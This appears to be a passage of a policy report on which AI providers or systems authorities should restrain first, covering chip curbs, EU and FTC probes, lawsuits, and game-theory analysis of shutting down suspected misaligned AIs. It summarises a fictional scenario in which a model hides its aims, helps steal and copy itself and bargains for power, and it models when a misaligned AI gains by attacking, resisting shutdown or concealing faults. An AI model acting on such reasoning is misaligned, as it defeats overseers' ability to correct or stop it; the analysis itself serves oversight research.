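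Moonshot has released a major model about every six months. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the company expects this gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, and that its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until around mid-2027. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, the Reuters report in The Business Times, adds that Moonshot is also trying to rent more computing power in Europe. The longer gap is a worst-case forecast. Data centres already supplying Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and US officials will decide case by case.

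A uniform rule can change which of the developers it covers is ahead. Suppose two developers each need six months to train a model, and a rule cuts off the computing power they rent abroad. Each can replace half of what it loses. The developer that rents a third of its computing power abroad now needs 7.2 months, and the one that rents 80% needs 10.

Within China, developers that have already adapted to domestic chips are most likely to gain. Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model on Huawei's chips. These developers may gain only relative to their rivals, though. Tencent's president said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*.

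Chinese chipmakers gain more clearly. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and is considering moving up to half of its budget to domestic suppliers, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. These suppliers can't yet meet the demand, but if they catch up, the US will have less to withhold next time.

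US developers also gain ground on Chinese ones. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Chinese models, previously three to six months behind, could fall as much as nine months behind. A longer lead over China might let a US developer be more careful, but probably not much more, because its closest competitors are other US companies.

The rule is only partly responsible for the delays. Zhipu had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November, but US companies' defences against distillation had already held it up. After these defences made Anthropic's and OpenAI's models harder to copy, Moonshot began distilling Google's and Meta's instead, a source told Reuters. Moonshot has denied that its Kimi K3 model owed its performance to distillation.

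### Choosing by incident, by threshold or by list

The blocks on ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok each began with a complaint about one provider, but the European Commission is looking at two companies together. It plans to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic after they disclosed that OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and that Claude had attacked three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October and was still assessing their replies on 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). It wants to know how many incidents there were, whether they affected European organisations and how the companies have changed their risk assessments since. Legal experts question whether the EU's AI Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research.

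The US Federal Trade Commission has sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence, to Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

An incident gives a regulator a concrete reason to act, but it also draws attention to companies that find and disclose their own failures. Suppose two developers each have four serious incidents a year, and one detects and reports three while the other reports one. A regulator that counts reports will investigate the first, although the second knows less about its own incidents. If Amodei is right that the problem runs across the industry, the Commission and the FTC are looking at only part of it.

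Choosing which company to restrain based on past incidents ignores what the other companies will do. Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic together keeps either from gaining at the other's expense, but Google and Meta could still gain from both. How much they gain would depend on the penalty. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine for a past incident has little effect on competition because it doesn't change the costs or benefits of further effort. If the Commission ordered a company to withdraw a model, its users would go elsewhere at once.

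The AI Act also places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and it presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. These providers must assess and reduce risks, document their safety tests and report serious incidents, as KultureGeek explains in *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

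If a provider withdraws its model and a rival trains a larger one to replace it, a threshold puts the rival under the same duties without any new decision. But a rival that takes over the users with a smaller existing model may stay below the threshold, and other developers may keep their models just below it. The threshold also doesn't determine which of the providers above it the Commission should inspect first.

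A third approach is to target several companies at once. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. They argue that the companies are breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering the public, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. If the court agreed, none of the five could use a newer model to take customers from the others.

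This approach deals with response effects better than the other two, because the most likely replacements for each company's models are also on the list. That may be a by-product, since the plaintiffs reportedly base their argument on the harm that each company threatens. Developers outside the list, including Amazon and the Chinese companies, could still expand. The court might also find the evidence stronger against some defendants and restrain only those.

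Other lawsuits name only OpenAI. Florida sued it in June and asked the judge in September to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. In October, eight more states sued, seeking among other things to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. If these lawsuits succeed, they would restrict OpenAI but not its rivals.

### Equal rules or the clearest case first

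OpenAI argued for equal treatment in its reply to Florida. A spokesperson said the company would work with states on policies for the "entire AI industry – not just one company", according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. OpenAI benefits if its rivals have to follow the same rules, but the case for equal treatment doesn't depend on its motives. If users can move to an equally dangerous product, restraining one provider mostly changes which provider causes the harm. A common rule prevents that, as long as it covers the products users would move to.

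Equal rules also make it harder to accuse an authority of singling out a company or a country. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target US firms, and Bloomberg reports that the planned investigations could worsen tensions. A threshold that applies to every provider would help the Commission rebut that accusation, though it might not satisfy Trump.

The case for acting at once on the provider with the clearest evidence is that a general rule takes time. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained its powers over general-purpose models more than five years later. Malaysia blocked Grok within days of sending its notices, and its regulator called this "a preventive and proportionate measure while legal and regulatory processes are ongoing". The abuse would have continued if Malaysia had waited for a rule on every image generator. If only one product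 has a feature, rivals may also be unable to replace it quickly, which keeps the response effect small.

A government can restrain one provider while it prepares a general rule for all of them, but the restraint may delay the rule, perhaps because the same officials have to fight the case in court. Suppose five providers each cause 10 units of harm a month, and a rule that halves the harm from all of them could take effect in six months. Restraining one provider now would prevent 10 units a month, but 4 of these would reappear at its rivals, leaving a net gain of 6 a month until the general rule replaces the restraint. Acting now is then better unless it delays the general rule by about 1.9 months or more. If 9 of the 10 units reappeared at rivals, even a delay of eight days would cancel the gain.

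The authority needs to know how much of the harm would move to rival products, and it can start by checking whether they share the fault. Grok's combination of a free image tool and a large social network was unusual, so blocking it alone was reasonable. The order against Fable 5 had a weaker basis, if Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 posed the same problem. Italy's complaint about ChatGPT fell between these two cases. Other chatbots raised the same privacy question, but blocking ChatGPT first got answers from the company with millions of users.

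An authority that restricts one provider can limit the damage from a wrong guess by setting an end date and publishing the fault that led to the restriction. Before that date, it can test rivals for the same fault and extend the restriction to any that have it. If users have already moved to one of those rivals, the authority should test that one first.

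## Which AI should be shut down when several may be misaligned?

The faults that led governments to restrict ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok were visible from outside. A misaligned AI may hide its fault, and it may resist shutdown. If several systems could be misaligned, an authority has to choose which to shut down first when they have reasons to mislead it, and the systems it leaves running will see what happened to the first.

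### A fictional case

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), written mainly by Steven Veld, presents such a choice in a fictional scenario. In 2027, three American companies are within a month of one another and the Chinese company DeepCent is more than six months behind. The leader, OpenBrain, has built Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research and secretly pursues its own aims. Elaris Labs, a close follower, has built Elara-3, which is aligned, meaning that it pursues the aims its developers intended. The officials who must choose between the two don't know this.

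After a whistleblower leaks a memo about Agent-4, the President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to evaluate each other. In a week they run hundreds of tests that would have taken people months to devise. Elara-3 grows confident that Agent-4 is working against its developers, but Agent-4 is more capable and casts enough doubt on Elara-3 to leave human experts unsure. The experts' report adds that a model misaligned in this way could probably resist retraining, so its developers would have to start again with a new model. The White House orders OpenBrain to stop every running copy of Agent-4 because the model is "more likely than not to be misaligned". Elara-3 keeps running under strict controls while the tests continue.

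The order comes too late. Chinese hackers have already stolen a copy of Agent-4 with the model's help. At DeepCent, the stolen copy has allied with the company's misaligned model, Deep-1, and made it far more capable. DeepCent soon decides to freeze its copy of Agent-4 too, but the model first copies itself to computers elsewhere in the world. By early November the US has fallen behind China for the first time. Agent-4 then leaks its own weights online, and more than a dozen governments that distrust the US start using it.

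The US gives Elaris Labs most of OpenBrain's computing power and narrowly regains the lead in December. By then the two misaligned models control enough weapons to bargain. The three AIs agree to divide outer space. Deep-2 (the improved Deep-1) gets half, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 gets a quarter on behalf of the US and its allies. A treaty shuts down about 90% of the world's AI computing power for some months, until a new AI can enforce the deal.

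The plot is one guess among many. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, finds the upheaval and the treaty "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", though he says similar things often happen in the group's role-playing exercises. Veld thinks a breakdown of the treaty followed by a world war was also plausible, and chose the peaceful branch largely because it was easier to model. But the scenario corrects what Kokotajlo calls a flaw in the group's earlier story, *AI 2027*, in which Agent-4 accepts its shutdown without a fight.

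### When each suspect accuses the other

A misaligned model has every reason to accuse its evaluator, so its accusation is worth nothing by itself. Officials who receive two accusations can still learn something from the pair. Suppose that before the tests they put the chance of misalignment at 60% for Agent-4 and 30% for Elara-3, independently. A misaligned model always accuses the other. An aligned model accuses a misaligned one 80% of the time and wrongly accuses an aligned one 10% of the time. These figures are illustrative, and they give the following chances once each model has accused the other:

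| Agent-4 | Elara-3 | Chance before the tests | Chance of two accusations | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | Misaligned | 18% | 100% | 29% |
| Misaligned | Aligned | 42% | 80% | 55% |
| Aligned | Misaligned | 12% | 80% | 16% |
| Aligned | Aligned | 28% | 1% | under 1% |

Adding the first two rows gives an 84% chance that Agent-4 is misaligned, up from 60%. The chance for Elara-3 rises from 30% to 45%. The two accusations make it almost certain that at least one model is misaligned, but which one officials suspect more depends mostly on what they believed before. If they had started at 50% for each model, both would have ended at 69%.

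Evidence from outside the tests therefore matters more than the tests' apparent thoroughness. The story contains some evidence of this kind. OpenBrain's own researchers wrote the memo, and Elaris Labs had kept its models' reasoning readable for months when its competitors had given that up for speed. The captions in the LessWrong copy, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, rate Elara-2, the predecessor of Elara-3, as mostly aligned and the other companies' models of that spring as misaligned.

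Anthropic and OpenAI set a precedent for mutual evaluation between companies in 2025, when they tested each other's models and published their findings on the same day. Anthropic said it had learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's results. The companies ran the tests themselves rather than having possibly misaligned models judge each other. Anthropic looked for the most worrying things a model might try if given the opportunity, but did not try to estimate how likely that opportunity was or whether the attempt would succeed. An authority would also need those estimates to rank models by their own risk.

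### Was it right to shut down Agent-4?

The White House's test is whether a model is more likely than not to be misaligned. It covers only that model, but the risk left after a shutdown also depends on which model then takes the lead. Suppose Agent-4, Elara-3 and Deep-1 pose risks of 12, 8 and 6 while all three are running. Deep-1 becomes more dangerous if it gains the lead, and much more so if no American model is left to compete with it. Agent-4 becomes more dangerous if Elara-3, the model best able to examine it, is shut down.

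| The US shuts down | Agent-4 | Elara-3 | Deep-1 | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 12 | 8 | 6 | 26 |
| Agent-4 | 0 | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Elara-3 | 20 | 0 | 6 | 26 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Given these numbers, the White House chooses correctly, even though its decision gives China the lead. But if Elara-3's own risk were above 10, shutting down both models would leave less risk than shutting down Agent-4 alone, because every US model would then be too dangerous to justify keeping the race close.

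But the table assumes that Agent-4 is gone once OpenBrain has switched it off. In the story, the shutdown drives the copy abroad to look for new hosts, and any risk this adds comes on top of the 18. If it adds more than 8, the shutdown order leaves the world worse off than if the US had shut down nothing. Officials can't make that calculation because they don't know that a copy exists. If a search can be done quickly, an authority in their position would do better to look for copies before announcing anything, and to keep the suspected system under tight control meanwhile.

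Cooperation with the other government would have changed the result more than a different choice of target. *StanislavKrym's Shortform* compares the story with another scenario in which both Agent-4 and its Chinese counterpart are shut down. The two countries then align their own AIs and have to negotiate only with the escaped Agent-4. StanislavKrym also questions the division of space in Veld's version, arguing that if Deep-2 and humanity could each destroy the other, they should get half each, unless Agent-4 escapes and claims a share. On that reasoning, each additional AI that survives with the power to wreck an agreement reduces humanity's share.

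### The case that rival AIs check each other

Whether to shut down an AI suspected of misalignment, and which one, depends on how misaligned AIs would treat each other. One view is that their aims conflict with one another's as much as with ours. On this view, AIs that want to control the future for different purposes can't share it, so each would try to stop the others. *The Polarity Problem*, which asks whether the future will have one dominant AI or several, begins with the natural thought that a power-seeking AI would prevent others from gaining comparable power.

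Humans could benefit from rivalry among AIs in two ways. An AI that reports a rival's misconduct earns trust and eliminates a competitor. And an AI that comes close to taking over threatens all the others, which then have a reason to side with humans against it. Suppose each rival independently has a 40% chance of noticing and exposing a takeover attempt. With three rivals, the chance that none of them exposes it is 22%. If an authority shuts one down, that chance rises to 36%. Shutting down the most observant rival reduces the chance of exposure the most, whatever that rival's own aims.

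Competition among AIs also affects when a misaligned one attacks. Suppose an AI has a 4% chance today of overpowering humanity, and this chance doubles each year as it gathers resources. It would then have to defeat the other AIs, and if it is one of four equally strong AIs, it has a one in four chance of doing so. Its overall chance of success is 1% if it attacks now and 8% if it attacks in three years, so it waits. Now suppose the number of equally strong AIs triples each year. If it waits one year, it has an 8% chance against humans but only a one in twelve chance against the other AIs, or about 0.7% overall. It does better to attack now, when humans would have a 96% chance of defeating it and could learn from the attempt.

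In this model, shutting down one of the four AIs improves the others' prospects for an early attack and a late one by the same proportion, so it does not make them more patient. A ban on new models does, because it removes the newcomers that were pushing them to attack early. The ban would still be worthwhile if humans used the extra time better than the existing AIs did, but stopping new development while leaving several suspect AIs running would give those AIs time to prepare.

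Having more developers also makes it more likely that at least one succeeds at alignment. Veld argues that a close race produces a wider variety of models, which makes both aligned and misaligned ones more likely to appear. For instance, if each company independently has a 30% chance of building an aligned model, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 66%, compared with 30% for a single company, but the chance that at least one of the three fails is 97%. The outcome then depends on whether the aligned or the misaligned models are stronger.

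Veld lists advantages for both aligned and misaligned AIs. An aligned AI can tell the truth about itself, which is easier to sustain under examination than a false story, and humans who recognise it as aligned will give it resources. In the scenario, this is how Elara-3 catches up. A misaligned AI can exploit any area where causing harm is easier than preventing it, and it doesn't have to wait for permission or obey the law. Veld says he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the group, which is part of the reason Elaris Labs succeeds.

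### The case that they combine against humans

The opposing view requires only that AIs find it easier to bargain with one another than with us, not that they be loyal to one another. Rival colonial powers, for example, hated each other but still agreed on how to divide territory, usually without inviting the people who lived there. A local leader who tried to play one power against another met each of them only occasionally, while the powers' diplomats met all the time and could give up what he offered in exchange for concessions elsewhere.

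Advanced AIs might have a larger advantage of this kind. They could exchange proposals far faster than humans could follow, and they might be able to inspect one another's aims directly and so trust agreements that humans could not check. They could also settle a dispute about the future by building a successor that serves each of them in agreed proportions. Humans who don't know how to verify an AI's aims could not be sure of getting their share, and the AIs would have little reason to share the gains with them.

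The other side can reply that colonial powers also fought each other constantly, and that some peoples did better than their neighbours by choosing the right ally. And an AI system that handles one request, keeps no memory of it and can't contact other systems has little chance to form an alliance, however clever it is. The dispute is therefore partly about how developers will deploy AI. The argument that AI systems will combine is much stronger for long-running agents with shared memory and open communication channels than for isolated ones.

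In Veld's scenario, Elara-3 tries to expose Agent-4, while Agent-4 and Deep-1 join forces because each expects to lose alone. In replies published by AI Futures Project, Veld explains to readers that the US has far more computing power, so Deep-1 is nearly certain to fall behind whichever American model leads. Deep-1 therefore accepts a risky partner. The pattern resembles the truel, in which the two weaker players aim at the strongest. Agent-4 and Deep-1 would each betray the other if it could seize power alone, and their alliance lasts because neither can. A shutdown that left one much stronger than the other might break up the alliance.

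Whether to shut down one of two equally dangerous, misaligned AIs depends on how likely they are to combine. Suppose the two pose a risk of 6 if they check each other and 20 if they combine, while either one running alone poses a risk of 10. Shutting one down then reduces the expected risk only if the chance that they would combine is above about 29%. Below that, an authority should leave both running until it can shut down both.

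With more than two systems, the choice depends partly on which ones would cooperate. Suppose A, B and C pose risks of 9, 9 and 11. A and B cooperate, and each would pose a risk of 5 without the other. C works alone. Shutting down C, the riskiest, leaves a total risk of 18, while shutting down A leaves 16, so A or B should be shut down first. If C had also been keeping A and B in check, the case for shutting it down later would be stronger.

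### Language models in attack-or-wait games

Experiments with current models can show how they respond to the structure of a conflict, though not what a superhuman AI would want. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini play a game in which all players choose simultaneously each round whether to attack or do nothing. The game ends once anyone attacks. A player does best if it attacks while the other does nothing, next best if nobody attacks, worse if both attack, and worst if it is attacked while doing nothing. Each model played 20 games under each of four sets of rules, for a total of 320 games.

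| Rules | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| Three players, unknown number of rounds | 81.3% |
| Two players who know there are ten rounds | 100% |
| Two players who can send public messages | 42.5% |

Nearly all attacks in the basic two-player game came in the first round. With three players, the models' written reasoning focused more on their own vulnerability and on striking before another player did.

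Reducing three players to two lowered the rate of conflict, but not necessarily because each player became less aggressive. If two players each had an independent 41% chance of attacking during a game, 65% of games would end in an attack. A third player with the same chance would raise that to 79%, close to the 81.3% that Chupilkin found. Most of the difference could therefore come from having one more player who might attack. This calculation is only a rough guide because it assumes that all players are equally likely to attack, and the models differed widely in aggression.

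When players know which round of a game is the last, restraint in that round can't earn any future benefit, so a player should attack then. If everyone expects that, there's no reason for restraint in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An AI that knows its shutdown date may be in a similar position, with nothing to gain from good behaviour after a certain point, unless it cares about what happens after it is shut down.

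In Chupilkin's game, letting AI players exchange messages cut the rate of conflict by about a third, even though they could break their promises. This result supports both sides of the dispute. If AIs can avoid attacking one another by talking, they are less likely to fight in ways that injure bystanders, but they are also better placed to cooperate against a third party. The game had no human player, so it can't show whether AIs would cooperate against humans. Chupilkin warns that the results may not generalise to states, and they may not generalise to AIs with real resources and stakes either.

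Other experiments have tested how language models respond to their own shutdown. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) cites work from 2023 to 2025 in which models resisted shutdown to finish a task, in one study even after researchers had explicitly told them to allow it. But a model that resists shutdown to finish its own task may not act to protect another model. Experiments on whether models act to keep others running would test the argument about coalitions more directly, particularly if the models had different developers and goals.

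### Systems that accept shutdown alone but not together

Agrawal and colleagues find that AIs that would each defer to humans when alone may not defer when they are together. Their model extends the off-switch game from the beginning of the report, in which a robot unsure of what its human wants does better to ask than to act.

In their example, two countries have AI systems that respond to cyberattacks. Both detect a threat to the undersea cables that carry internet traffic. Each AI can act at once, wait for human approval or switch off. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the AI in the row:

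| | Other acts | Other waits | Other is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| Waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| Switches off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If the other AI is off, waiting is worth 5 and acting is worth 4, so each AI by itself defers to its humans. If the other waits, waiting is worth 6 and acting is worth 4. But if the other acts, waiting is worth 2 and acting is worth 3. There are therefore two equilibria, one in which both wait and get 6 each, and one in which both act and get 3 each. In the second, each AI acts only because it expects the other to, not because it has become less willing to accept human control.

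With the payoffs in the table, an AI that thinks the other will wait with probability *p*, and will otherwise act, expects 2 + 4*p* from waiting and 3 + *p* from acting. It therefore trusts the other enough to wait if *p* is above one third. Switching off either AI would make the other defer again, so here the response effect of a shutdown is helpful, and it makes no difference which AI is shut down.

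When there is a third AI, shutting it down can have the opposite effect. Suppose A and B are in this position and each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will wait. An authority then shuts down C, and A concludes that B, fearing the same treatment, is now less likely to wait. If A's estimate falls to 30%, waiting is worth 3.2 to A and acting 3.3, so A acts, even though its aims haven't changed and nobody has threatened it.

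Agrawal and colleagues' main results concern AIs that share the humans' real payoff but are unsure what it is. In this version, the human sometimes makes mistakes. When the parameter for human error is set to 1, the human approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time. An AI that is confident enough in its action would rather act without approval than risk a wrong refusal. If its estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, it waits for approval only if the curve's average is between −0.5 and 0.5.

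If the combined value of several AIs' actions is the sum of their separate values, then AIs that would each defer alone also defer as a group, however many there are. A small departure from this can break the result. Suppose two AIs each estimate the average value of their own action at 0.4, so each would defer alone, but there is a bonus of 0.15 if both act. If one acts, the other's action is worth 0.55 on average. This is above the limit, so the other acts too, and both acting is an equilibrium.

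Under the same formula, shutting down one AI could make the survivor less obedient. If the two AIs' actions interfere, an action that one AI values at 0.6 might be worth 0.15 less when the other is also acting. At 0.45, the AI will wait for approval. Once an authority shuts the other down, the value returns to 0.6 and the survivor stops asking for approval. An evaluation of the survivor while both were running would have found it deferential.

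Agrawal and colleagues note that their model holds the AIs' beliefs fixed, whereas repeated encounters could reduce uncertainty or cause new instability. They suggest that designers reward deference, or arrange the AIs' tasks so that the value of each depends as little as possible on the others. An authority could also check for such dependence before deciding which systems it can safely shut down separately.

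### What one shutdown tells the next system

Shutting down one AI may change the survivors' beliefs even if it does not change their payoffs. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard account of war between states to conflict between humans and AIs. Fighting destroys resources, so there is usually some division of them that both sides would prefer to war. They fight anyway when they disagree about who would win, or when they can't trust each other to keep a bargain. Goldstein's argument concerns AIs with roughly human-level power, because much weaker ones would pose little threat and much stronger ones would not need to bargain.

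Suppose humans and an AI called B are in dispute over resources worth 100. B has a 30% chance of winning a fight, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. B expects 20 from fighting and humans expect 60, so any deal that gives B between 20 and 40 is better for both. B then sees an authority shut down another AI, A.

If the shutdown goes smoothly, B may cut its estimate of its own chances to 15%, and would then settle for as little as 5. If A escapes and everybody knows it, both sides might raise their estimate of B's chances to 55%. B would want at least 45 and humans would concede up to 65, so a deal is still possible, though humans would have to concede more. The dangerous case is the one in Veld's story, where only the AIs know about the escape. B then wants at least 45, but humans still think it has a 30% chance and will give no more than 40, so no deal satisfies both.

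Agreement on the odds is therefore useful in itself, and an authority can promote it by publishing what happened in the first shutdown, including what went wrong. Goldstein expects humans and AIs to disagree often about the odds, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, there has never been a war between humans and AIs, and AIs may analyse the same information differently. The difficulty of measuring capabilities would matter most for whichever system evaluators understood least.

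A system may also be less likely to fight a shutdown if the authority offers to freeze it and possibly run it again, rather than delete it. A system facing deletion gains nothing by submitting. With a 30% chance of winning, it expects a payoff of 20 from fighting, so it fights. It would accept deletion only if it thought its chance was below 10%. If B were offered a freeze instead, it would accept the shutdown if it believed the promise and valued the prospect of running again at more than 20. Making A the same promise and keeping it would make the offer more believable to B.

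Bargains also fail when power is shifting. If B has a 30% chance of winning this year and will have a 70% chance next year, humans can expect 60 from fighting now but at most 40 from any deal B would accept next year. Humans then have a reason to act now unless B can bind itself not to use its future strength, and B, knowing this, has a reason to prepare. An authority choosing between two equally strong suspects therefore has a reason to start with the one whose power is growing faster, since any agreement with it will break down sooner. Goldstein would rather cap the growth of AI capabilities, which would remove the reason for either side to strike early.

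A smooth shutdown might persuade B both that fighting is hopeless and that its own turn is coming. The first belief discourages resistance, but the second encourages it, because an AI that thinks its own shutdown has become more likely will sacrifice more to fight it, as in the earlier calculation with Saklakov's formula. Which effect is larger depends on the standard the authority applies. If it shuts down only systems that fail a published test, a system that expects to pass has no reason to think its own shutdown has become more likely, whereas an unexplained choice alarms every system.

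An AI that learns humans will soon rein it in may attempt a takeover even if it will probably fail. A reader of Veld's scenario asked how risky such a "last gasp" would be. The scenario's misaligned AIs put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10%, but Veld says that without a deal they would have attacked at once, because they expected to lose all influence anyway. By that logic, a series of announced shutdowns is most dangerous near its end, when the last suspects can see that waiting won't help them.

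The choice of which system to shut down first also affects how honest the others will be. In the scenario, Elara-2 tells its developers the truth about its own behaviour, so they notice when its alignment begins to drift and can correct it. A system like that leaves more evidence of its faults than one that conceals them. If officials shut down the system with the longest record of admitted problems, they may remove the one they could have repaired, and any other system that can read about the decision will learn to admit less.
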